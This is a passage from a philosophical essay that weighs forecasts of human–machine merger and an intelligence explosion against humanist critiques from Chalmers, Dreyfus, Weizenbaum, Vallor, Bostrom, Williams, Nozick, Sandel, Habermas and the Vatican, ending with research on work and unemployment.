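In a 2005 chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves. Chess is an unusually clear case because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, whereas in most of life a person could still contribute by deciding what to aim for.

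A merged person could save time by approving goals instead of every plan. At 10 bits a second, someone could give 288,000 bits of instructions in an eight-hour day, or nearly 58,000 words, which should be enough to direct a great deal of work. But people can already type or dictate instructions to AI systems, so an implant would add little for anyone who can do either.

The alternative is to let the artificial part make most of the decisions, as Kurzweil predicts. The merged person could then keep up with other machines, because few decisions would depend on the brain's speed. But such a person would be hard to distinguish from an AI system with a human passenger. The person would have kept up only if the artificial part is really part of them.

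### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Philosophers usually approach this question through a simpler case, in which the new parts do exactly what the old ones did. Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of a person's brain each month with silicon parts that respond to every signal as the original neurons would have. After 100 months, no biological brain is left. If the person survives each month's replacement, the person at the end is the same one who started.

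An argument of this form needs support for its individual steps, because removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but removing enough grains does. Chalmers relies on the continuity of consciousness, which he defended with a separate argument in the 1990s.

Chalmers imagines gradually replacing a person's neurons with silicon parts that do the same job, so the person behaves as before and still says that coffee smells good. If consciousness vanished along the way, it might disappear all at once when a single neuron was replaced, which seems arbitrary. Otherwise it would fade, and at some stage the person would smell almost nothing while sincerely believing, with no fault in their reasoning, that the smell was as strong as ever. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that consciousness would survive. He is fairly confident that gradual replacement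 preserves the person, and less sure that scanning a brain, destroying it and building a copy would.

The philosopher Susan Schneider is more doubtful in *Artificial You* (2019). She points out that nobody knows whether silicon can support consciousness, or whether anyone could make a part that matches a neuron in every way that matters. She suggests a test in which doctors replace a brain area involved in consciousness with a chip and ask whether the patient has lost any experience. The test could expose a faulty chip, but it could not confirm that a chip preserves experience, because a patient whose brain worked exactly as before would report no change even if some experience had been lost.

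Schneider also questions the idea, common among people who favour merger, that a person is a pattern of information that could continue in a different material. If someone scanned your brain and ran the same pattern on a computer while you were still alive, there would be two copies of the pattern. They could not both be the one person you were, and most people would say you were still the one in your body. So having the right pattern cannot be enough to make something you. Gradual replacement avoids this problem because there is only ever one brain, but it ends with the same silicon pattern that the scan would have produced. Kurzweil noticed this puzzle too, and thought that gradual replacement preserved identity, since our bodies replace much of their material anyway.

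Chalmers seems to have the better argument about replacements that work exactly as neurons do. Schneider's doubts have more force against the merger Kurzweil forecasts, because the new parts would add memories, abilities and perhaps aims that the person never had, until the original brain did a thousandth of the thinking. Chalmers's argument that consciousness survives doesn't cover that case, because it depends on the brain working exactly as before.

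Someone could answer that children also become adults with very different minds, and we don't say that the children have died. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is continuity of memory, character and intentions, which comes in degrees. On that view, a slow merger in which each change built on the last might preserve most of what matters for a long time, but a sudden thousandfold expansion probably would not.

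Schneider recommends caution until we know more about consciousness and the self. That seems sensible for anyone considering permanently replacing healthy parts of their brain. The same caution is a much weaker objection to an implant that helps a paralysed person speak, since the implant leaves the person's own thinking intact.

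## Whether human judgement is calculation

Kurzweil's merged person would leave 99.9 per cent of their thinking to a computer. That makes sense only if a computer can do every kind of thinking the brain did, including judging what matters in a situation and what to do about it. Humanist critics of AI have doubted this since the 1960s. They also question whether intelligence is a single quantity and whether more of it brings good judgement, as many of the forecasts assume.

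### Intelligence as a single quantity

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single score such as IQ gives some information about a person's abilities. Machines need not follow this pattern. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, write that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI far exceeds us at some tasks, but they consider it hopeless at others that any child can do.

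A single scale also requires somebody to decide how much each ability counts. Suppose a person scores 40 in mathematics and 90 in household repairs, while a machine scores 95 and 10. With equal weights, the person wins by 65 to 52.5. If mathematics counts three times as much as repairs, the machine wins by about 74 to 52.5. Neither weighting is the correct one, so the question of whether the machine is more intelligent than the person has no definite answer.

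Good's definition avoids the problem. His ultraintelligent machine beats the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, so it comes out ahead whatever the weights. Chalmers's chain of machines, each 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, does need a scale, and so does Kurzweil's billionfold increase in intelligence. The growth equation needs only a measure of how much research machines can do. The objection is therefore serious for forecasts of how intelligent machines will become, but much less so for the claim that they could speed up AI research. (Hanson's question, how many separate abilities intelligence contains, is one that evidence could answer.)

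### Dreyfus on rules and skill

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers had inherited a mistake about reasoning that went back to Plato. When Euthyphro is about to turn in his own father for murder, Socrates asks him for a standard that would settle whether any action is pious. Plato went on to require that people be able to state all real knowledge in explicit definitions, so by his standard a cook who works by taste has no real knowledge of cooking. Hobbes later wrote that reason "is nothing but reckoning", and Leibniz hoped that people would one day settle their disputes by calculating with pen and ink. In Dreyfus's account, the digital computer looked like the machine that thinkers in this tradition had been waiting for.

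A rule does not settle when to apply it. A learner driver who knows to stop at red lights also has to know that a police officer may wave the traffic through. A second rule can cover the officer, but it needs its own exceptions, for instance for someone wearing a police costume to a fancy-dress party. Nobody works through such a list while driving. Aristotle made a similar point about blame. He could find no formula for how far a person may go wrong before deserving it, and thought that we have to perceive the answer in each case.

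Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described five stages in learning a skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speeds the instructor recommends, while an expert feels when to change and often can't explain how. The brothers thought that experts no longer follow rules, even unconsciously, and instead respond to each situation by its likeness to thousands of earlier ones. If so, a program built from the rules experts report will perform like a competent learner at best.

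Dreyfus also argued that skill depends on having a body. Someone who walks into a kitchen ignores nearly everything in it but immediately notices smoke. A program that starts from a list of isolated facts has to work out which of them matter, which was proving extremely hard in 1972. Dreyfus believed that people rarely face this problem, because their needs and practised ways of moving around already make some things stand out. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who wrote the book's preface, summarised the conclusion by saying that computers are limited "not so much by being mindless, as by having no body".

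Dreyfus accepted that someone could in principle build an artificial being that thinks, using parts sufficiently like those of a human being. But according to a summary of *Mind Over Machine* on the PhilPapers index, a machine with human-like intelligence would need a body more or less like ours and an upbringing in a similar society.

### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum's doubts grew out of ELIZA, a program he built at MIT in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Berry explains in *The Limits of Computation* that it looked for keywords and turned the user's own sentence into a reply. It ranked "everybody" above "I", so a user who complained about what everybody thought of them might be asked whom in particular they had in mind. The program understood nothing, but some of Weizenbaum's colleagues asked for privacy while they confided in it, according to Front Porch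 Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025). He was more alarmed when psychiatrists suggested using such programs with real patients.

Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding, a computation that someone can program, from choosing. According to the SSRC's summary of the book, choosing is the product of judgement, which can take in emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

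Suppose someone has two job offers. One pays £15,000 a year more, and the other would let them see their elderly mother 100 more times a year. They should stay near their mother if each extra visit is worth more than £150 to them, and take the money if it is worth less. A computer can do this sum, but it cannot work out from the sum what a visit is worth. Weizenbaum would add that most people have no such price in mind, and that anyone who made the choice by finding one would have misunderstood it.

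A defender of calculation could reply that people are unaware of most of what their brains do. Someone who can't name a price may still be weighing the two jobs in a way that a program could reproduce. This is a fair reply, so we cannot tell from how a choice feels whether it involves calculation.

### What computers cannot do and what they ought not to do

Weizenbaum made one claim about what computers cannot do and another about what they ought not to do, and readers have often confused the two. The first claim is narrower than his critics thought. The AI pioneer John McCarthy thought he meant that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He had also written that it would be wrong to declare something impossible for computers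 just because nobody yet knows how to do it.

He claimed that a computer learns about the world through a different kind of life, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns. Front Porch Republic quotes two of his examples. The first is knowledge that comes from having a human body, or even from having a hand, and any description of it in symbols leaves out something essential. The second is what people learn only because other people have treated them as human beings.

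Weizenbaum's second claim does not depend on the first. In a passage that Berry quotes, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes get them right, but insists that they "ought not be given such tasks". In an early review, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) took the immorality of such uses to be the subject of the whole book.

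McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but does other harm. He feared that patients who confided in a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, as he thought many surgeons come to see everyone, including themselves.

That fear is a prediction about patients, so reflection alone can't confirm it. It also leaves out people who can't find or afford a therapist, for whom the alternative to a machine may be no help at all. Front Porch Republic cites a 2022 study in which 55 per cent of participants preferred AI-based therapy, and a 2025 survey of American teenagers in which 31 per cent of those who regularly used AI companions found them at least as satisfying to talk to as people. These figures show that many people like such systems, but they don't measure how using them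 affects a person's self-image, which was Weizenbaum's concern.

His argument about courts is stronger. In 1972 he had warned that when a computer makes a decision, nobody is responsible for "what the machine says", so there is nobody to argue with. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons, and the judge has to answer for the sentence. Making the software more accurate would not give the defendant anyone to ask. Requiring a judge to approve each of the software's verdicts would help only if the judge really reconsidered them.

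### Lanier's metaphor and Vallor's mirror

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier attacked the wider outlook behind the forecasts, which he called "cybernetic totalism". Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008) quotes the start of his list of its beliefs, which include that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality and that people are nothing more than such patterns. Lanier accepted the computer as a metaphor for the mind but objected to people treating it as the only one. Weizenbaum had made a similar argument to McCarthy, telling him that his main point was that no single way of seeing the world, whether it comes from computing, science, religion or politics, is enough to understand it.

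Kurzweil did not defend everything on the list. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply on Edge, he agreed with Lanier that dismissing subjective experience as unreal or unimportant is a mistake. They disagreed more about progress. Lanier thought hardware was improving quickly while software was not, and *Wired* ran Lanier's essay with a subtitle about how "stupid software" would save the future.

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that today's AI systems reflect recorded human thought and conduct. Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves* quotes her description of them as "immense mirrors of human intelligence" that do not think for themselves. They can reflect only what is in their data, and in a passage that *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror* quotes, she points out that the data contain only what some people thought worth recording. Most people in history left few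 records, and a review for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science mentions her worry that the training data contain far too much English.

Developers could reduce that problem by collecting better data. Vallor's other objection is harder to answer. She argues that AI systems have no lived experience and therefore lack practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. People acquire it by acting and living with the results. A nurse who has sat with many dying patients may know when to stop talking, and very little of what taught her this is recorded anywhere. A model trained on every book about grief has learned only from descriptions of it.

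### What AI systems had done by late 2026

Dreyfus argued that people can tell what is relevant in a situation because they have bodies. Language models have no bodies, yet they usually pick out what is relevant in an ordinary sentence, a legal document or a large computer program. In METR's tests, they also often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. Weizenbaum argued that no general solution to the problem of understanding language was possible, but models now converse on almost any subject, whether or not we call this understanding. Lanier hoped that bad software would hold up progress, but it has not.

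Comparing AI to a mirror is misleading if it implies that AI can produce nothing new. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without seeing any human games. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, if it holds up, cannot have been copied from an existing solution. Reinforcement learning lets models practise and improve on what they have read, at least where a computer can check the result.

Dreyfus was right about the method, however. Nobody built a good language model by asking experts for their rules. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described two opposed ideas from the 1950s of what computers could become. One was to program the mind's symbols and rules, the other to imitate the way a brain learns. The second produced today's systems, which learn from examples, as the brothers thought skilled people do. But they doubted that even neural networks would generalise as people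 do without human needs and a human body. That now looks far too pessimistic for text, mathematics and code, though the body may still matter more for physical work.

If a computer can match human judgement by calculating, that doesn't show that human judgement is calculation. A computer can forecast a storm by solving equations, although the air isn't solving any. Similarly, a model can match a good doctor's diagnoses, but the doctor may reach them some other way. Only the results matter for forecasting an intelligence explosion, but they matter less for Weizenbaum's question of whether people should think of themselves as information processors.

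The evidence on judgement is mixed. Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in most of Anthropic's comparisons. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not produce results that the original authors would accept, and the 936 agents that published their own studies rarely introduced a new idea. Better models may not repeat these failures.

A more lasting difficulty is that a model cannot practise effectively without a test of how well it did. A proof can be checked automatically, but there is no automatic test of whether a judge's sentence was just or whether a grieving friend felt understood. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of such answers, but the model then learns what the raters approve of, which is fairly close to Vallor's image of AI as a mirror.

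Current systems also keep little of what they learn on the job. According to The Week, Nick Bostrom compares them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". If practical wisdom comes from years of experience, this is a serious gap. But it is an engineering problem that several companies have good reason to solve.

Other parts of the humanist argument don't depend on how well machines perform. Even if the software never made a mistake, a defendant would have nobody to hold responsible for its decisions. A model that described grief perfectly might still never have lost anyone. And computing would still be only one way of understanding people. Because these claims aren't about performance, no test score could refute them, but they also give no reason to expect machines to fail at anything. A critic who relies only on them is no longer arguing that an intelligence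 explosion is impossible.

### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept much of this, and many do. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not to decide what to want. A forecast of rain gives you a reason to take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. Hume even wrote that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger is not contrary to reason.

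Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim about machines in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be far better than any person at all of these and use them only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system whose final goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

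*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* calls the orthogonality thesis analogous to Hume's view but narrower. The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Suppose that some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is bad, move people to act without a desire. Bostrom points out that a machine might have other desires strong enough to override such a belief. It might also become extremely intelligent without forming the belief, or work so differently from us that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

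Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is really worth doing and then want to do it. They can cite Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. This seems irrational, and one might expect a much more intelligent being to notice. Bostrom answers that the man may lack some faculty that full rationality requires but could still be excellent at planning, and that a machine without that faculty could be just as effective at achieving its goals.

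The answer is convincing about what is possible, but it doesn't show what is likely, and Bostrom says his thesis concerns only what is possible. He also thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Language models make this less obvious. If Vallor is right that they reflect recorded human conduct, their aims may be more familiar than Bostrom's examples suggest. That is only mildly reassuring, because the records contain plenty of greed and cruelty and because a model can describe kindness accurately without being kind.

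The orthogonality thesis is consistent with much of what Weizenbaum said about choosing. In the example of the two jobs, the calculation takes the value of a visit as given, and according to Bostrom, more intelligence would not necessarily improve that value. He and the humanists agree that a machine can become much more intelligent without becoming any wiser or kinder. This undermines the expectation that machines will produce good results simply because they are very intelligent.

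This is not a problem for Good's argument that machines could design better machines. Once somebody has set that goal, choosing which experiment to run is a question about means, and the next model's performance helps show whether the choice was good. Machines could fail to develop good research judgement, and people would then remain the kind of bottleneck that Tadepalli models. But Anthropic's comparison suggests that machines are already developing it, and they can do so without knowing what a visit to one's mother is worth.

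## What the forecasts leave out of a good life

Kurzweil measures the future by calculations per second, years' worth of progress and length of life. These figures don't measure whether people still spend time with their families. Humanist critics object that the forecasts, even if they all came true, would leave out non-logical values, the things people care about without having reasoned their way to them, such as love, loyalty, beauty and reverence.

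Kurzweil does mention beauty and love. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes evolution as moving towards more of both, along with greater intelligence, as if all three increased together. If the orthogonality thesis is right, greater intelligence doesn't guarantee more beauty or love.

An argument about what is worth having can give people a reason not to want the future Kurzweil describes, or to pursue it differently. It can't show that machines will fail to improve themselves, because undesirable things can still happen. It can count against a forecast only where the forecast depends on people's choices. World population fell short of the 1960 formula's prediction because people wanted smaller families, and healthy people could likewise turn down brain implants.

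### Williams on endless life

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that living forever would be a misfortune. He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir of life. She has been 42 for 300 years, and nothing gives her joy any more. In the end she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

Williams thought death was bad for anyone who still had categorical desires, meaning desires that give a person a reason to stay alive. Wanting to see your daughter grow up is one, but wanting lunch is not, since lunch matters only if you are going to be alive anyway. According to Pomona College's course notes *Williams on immortality*, only getting what you want can satisfy a categorical desire, whereas you can also deal with other desires by getting rid of them. Further notes from Pomona College give the example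 of small children who hate losing but are just as content not to play, and so have no categorical desire to win.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. People have a reason to go on living only while they have categorical desires.
2. Someone whose character stays much the same will eventually run out of them.
3. Someone whose character changes enough to keep supplying new ones will become a person whose life they cannot now look forward to as their own.
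4. So an endless life would either become unbearably boring or stop being theirs.

The second premise is the weakest. *Kierkegaard on the Desirability of Immortality* (2024) points out that people can enjoy the same experience repeatedly, so they may not need new ones to avoid boredom. The philosopher John Martin Fischer made a similar point in 1994. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can may never want to climb it again, but music and good meals keep their appeal if we don't have them too often. Some of these repeatable desires are also categorical, such as the wish to see your daughter, which remains after you have seen her today. Tsuruta also concludes in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* that an immortal life can be desirable.

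According to a summary by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that Williams's reasoning applies as much to a very long life as to an endless one. IEET adds that nobody knows whether a real person would be tired of life at 342.

Kurzweil's forecast would make lives very long but not endless. He expects medicine to reach the point where each year of research adds at least a year to people's remaining lives, but accidents would still happen. If everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at 1 in 2,000, about that of a young adult in a rich country, people would live 2,000 years on average, and half would die within about 1,400.

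Supporters of longer lives often accuse critics like Williams of mistaking familiar limits for good things. *Cryonics* (1991), a partisan magazine for people who hope to be frozen and later revived, counted him among the "apologists for death". Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord made the charge more carefully in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They argue that anyone who thinks longer lives would be worse should say whether shorter ones would be better, and if not, explain why the present length is about right. Life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, and hardly anyone wants to reverse that.

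Williams can partly answer this, because his limit depends on when a person's desires run out, not on custom. But he gives no reason to think that most people reach it at 80. His argument is also no objection to preventing early deaths, including those of the nearly 5 million children who die each year before they are five. He holds that death is an evil for people who still have reasons to live.

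Elina was free to stop taking the elixir. Williams therefore gives people a reason not to want a life they could never end, but little reason to reject a treatment for ageing they could stop at any time.

### Nozick's experience machine

Robert Nozick asked readers of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose their experiences for the next two.

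Nozick thought we have reasons to refuse a better set of experiences, so something besides experience must matter. We want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality that people did not make.

Some of the reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine may come from a preference for the life we already have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. When he didn't describe their real lives, about half chose to stay. So people's refusal to enter is weaker evidence than Nozick assumed. But the other half chose to leave without any promise of a better life, which suggests that many people do care whether their lives are real.

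Nozick's experience machine resembles the virtual worlds that Kurzweil expects people to enter through devices in their brains. David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that life in a virtual world can still be real life. Nozick's machine runs a programme its user chose in advance, but people in a shared virtual world could make new decisions and meet one another. This seems right, so Nozick's argument is not an objection to virtual reality in general.

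He does have a good objection to judging the future by how pleasant it feels. Suppose a father spends ten happy years in the machine bringing up children who don't exist, while his real children grow up without him. His experiences may be as good as any father's, but he has not loved or been loyal to anyone during those years. A forecast of constant happiness leaves out that difference, which is a reason not to want such a future for its happiness alone.

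### Sandel on gifts and mastery

Michael Sandel was thinking mainly of genetics when he wrote *The Case against Perfection* (2007), but his argument extends to any technology that improves healthy people. It can be put in four steps:

1. Nobody fully earns their talents, which are partly a gift, whether from God, nature or luck.
2. Remembering this makes people humbler about success and more willing to help those who were less lucky.
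3. The drive to improve ourselves and our children treats talents as something to master, so people who give in to it tend to forget that talents are a gift.
4. So enhancement would cost us something important even if it were safe and everyone could afford it.

He was especially worried about parents. They cannot choose what their children will be like, and he thought this taught them an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he took from the theologian William F. May. Parents who designed their child would miss that lesson, however much they loved the child.

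Sandel used insurance to explain how luck supports solidarity. Suppose one person in a hundred will get a disease that costs £100,000 to treat, and nobody knows who it will be. All hundred have a reason to pay £1,000 into a fund. If a test identified the unlucky person, the other 99 would be better off leaving the fund and would stay only out of concern for that person. If the person had also turned down an enhancement that prevents the disease, some of the 99 would blame that person for getting it.

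The philosopher Frances Kamm replied to Sandel in 2005 that people can want an enhancement for what it does, without a general wish for mastery. A nurse might want a better memory to make fewer mistakes. Disease is also unbidden, yet Sandel did not object to curing it, because he thought medicine restores people's natural abilities. But it is hard to separate restoring natural abilities from enhancing them. A vaccine gives people an immunity they never had, and ageing is natural although it kills more people than anything else.

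Sandel's claim about solidarity is partly a prediction, and the record is mixed. Many countries set up public health insurance in the twentieth century, while doctors were gaining far more control over disease. His argument is still a good warning about attitude. A person could be grateful for a longer life or a better memory and still think that others deserve help, so the argument is mostly an objection to how people might pursue the future Kurzweil describes.

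### Habermas on designers and the designed

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas asked what would happen to equality if some people designed others. He thought people can treat one another as free and equal only if each can see their life as their own. Teenagers can argue with their upbringing and reject much of it, but someone whose parents chose genes for musical talent cannot argue with the genes. The child can also never design the parents. Habermas concluded that parents should not choose their children's talents, though they could prevent a serious disease because the child would almost certainly have agreed to that.

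Critics reply that nobody chooses their own genes, and that a child is no freer when chance decides them. Some effects of upbringing, such as a first language, are permanent too. A child with a better memory could also use it for a career that the parents hated.

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) addresses the wider worry that enhancement threatens dignity. He distinguished dignity as moral status, which entitles someone to basic respect, from dignity as a quality, which a person shows by acting admirably. He thought designed or greatly enhanced people could have both without diminishing anyone else's. He suggested that a hunter-gatherer might already see modern people as posthuman. Societies have also learned to recognise the equal standing of people they once excluded, so they might do the same for posthumans.

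This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks designed people would deserve less respect, but less so to Habermas, who was asking how such people would see themselves and their makers. We don't know the answer, because nobody has yet grown up with talents their parents designed.

His objection does not apply to adults who choose brain implants for themselves, but a version of it could apply later. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of a merged person's thinking ran on a company's computers. The company could change the person's memories or aims in an update, and the person could not do the same to the company. Laws or private hardware might prevent this, so the argument counts only against a merger on those terms.

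### The Vatican on human dignity

The fullest religious statement of the humanist case is *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education. It argues that the word "intelligence" is misleading when applied to machines, because human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body and relationships with others, while AI only performs tasks. It adds that even an artificial general intelligence that appeared truly intelligent would "remain functional in nature". Like Weizenbaum's point about responsibility in the courts, this is not a prediction about how well machines will perform.

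Their more relevant claim is that a person's dignity does not depend on skills or success, so someone who is unconscious has as much of it as anyone else. They base this on the belief that God made people in his image, but many non-believers also think that the unconscious and the very young have equal dignity. If this claim is right, people would lose no dignity when machines overtook them.

*Antiqua et Nova* also uses the term "digital reductionism" for setting aside the parts of life that nobody can compute and then forgetting them. It quotes the French novelist Georges Bernanos, who was less afraid of the growing number of machines than of people who learn from childhood to want only what machines can give. If people stopped wanting anything else, a world full of excellent machines would satisfy them completely, and the forecasts could seem to succeed.

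The dicasteries also warn that people who look to AI for meaning risk idolatry, and that they would really be worshipping themselves, since people made the AI. In a note, they criticise those who want to overcome human biology for treating the body as an obstacle. This criticism fits Kurzweil's forecast fairly well, since in it the original brain does a thousandth of the thinking.

The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) calls the search for immortality through technology "both naive and arrogant", but the commission also writes that people should not resign themselves to all of life's limitations. This partly answers the charge that critics mistake human limits for good things, though the commission does not say which limits we should accept.

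Pope Leo XIV took his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to an earlier industrial revolution. In December 2025, he said that AI had opened new horizons for creativity but might weaken people's capacity for wonder and contemplation, according to Inside the Vatican's *Letter #100, 2025, Friday, December 5* (2025). He signed his encyclical on AI, a formal letter on Church teaching, in 2026, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In a speech to Catholic lawmakers in August, he described human dignity and AI as "one of the defining questions of our age" (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*).

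The encyclical calls for strong regulation and asks developers to put the common good before profit, according to AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*. The article covers a speech Pope Leo gave to AI researchers on 30 October. He told them that the ethical principles were already known and that the world now needed institutions to apply them, with independent oversight and remedies for harm. He also said that machines are tools and should not have legal status or make life-or-death decisions.

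Most of this concerns how people pursue AI. AP also reports that Leo insists the future of AI is not predetermined, which conflicts with Vinge's view that competition leaves people little choice. Leo also disagrees with people who would grant some machines moral status. The claim that dignity doesn't depend on ability can't settle that dispute, because a machine might have moral status for another reason, for instance if it could suffer.

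### Work when machines do everything better

In *Antiqua et Nova*, the two dicasteries value work not only for the wage but as a way to grow and build relationships, and they argue that technology should not increasingly replace it. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would be left if technology did replace work. He imagines a "solved world", in which technology can do everything physically possible and people have also solved their political problems.

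Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy, because people could still fill their time with hobbies, exercise and raising children. In deep redundancy, they would have no practical reason to do those things either. A pill could keep them as fit as running does, a machine could give them a skill without practice, and a robot might look after their children better than they could.

He still finds much that could make such a life worth living. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now and have richer experiences. They could do some things for their own sake, such as singing or walking in the hills. They could also invent purposes, as we do in games. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, use clubs to get the ball to the hole because they would not be playing golf if they carried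 it there.

Chess gives some support to this. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people still play and care which human wins. *The Economist*, discussing the book in *What will humans do if technology solves everything?* (2024), similarly expected people to keep enjoying victories over one another after AI had overtaken them in art and sport.

But a game is a poor substitute for being needed. A family may die if a firefighter stops trying, while little happens if a golfer stops trying. Bostrom's better answer is that some purposes involve a particular person. If you promised to sing at a friend's wedding, a machine that sang more beautifully would not keep your promise. A mother who wants to see her son may not want a more attentive robot instead. A machine can't take over these roles by performing better, because the other person isn't looking for the best performance. However,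 the roles may be too few to fill a life, and they would disappear if people came to prefer machines.

The research on unemployment gives humanists more reason to worry. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel examined Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed, in a study published in 1933. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. Many of the men could hardly say how they had spent the day. In *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009), Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined several hundred later studies and found psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people, compared with 16 per cent of those with jobs. Part of the gap exists because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs, but studies that follow the same people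 over time also find that unemployment harms mental health.

Lack of work may not be the main reason unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed long-term unemployed Germans and found that they became more satisfied when they officially retired. Their days changed little, but they were no longer expected to work. If machines did all the work, nobody would be expected to have a job.

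People also seem to need very little work to get the benefit. In *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (2019), Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found in British survey data that up to eight hours of paid work a week did about as much for mental health as a full-time job. So Keynes's 15-hour week might have been as good for people's mental health as full-time work.

None of these studies shows what would happen to people who had never been needed. Retired people can look back on a career, and a one-day job is still a job that somebody wants done. The evidence does suggest that a world without work need not be miserable, which weakens one objection to it. The transition looks more dangerous, because many people would have lost their jobs while their neighbours still had theirs and still judged others by whether they worked. Even someone who would welcome the end of work therefore has a reason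 to care about the pace and order of automation.
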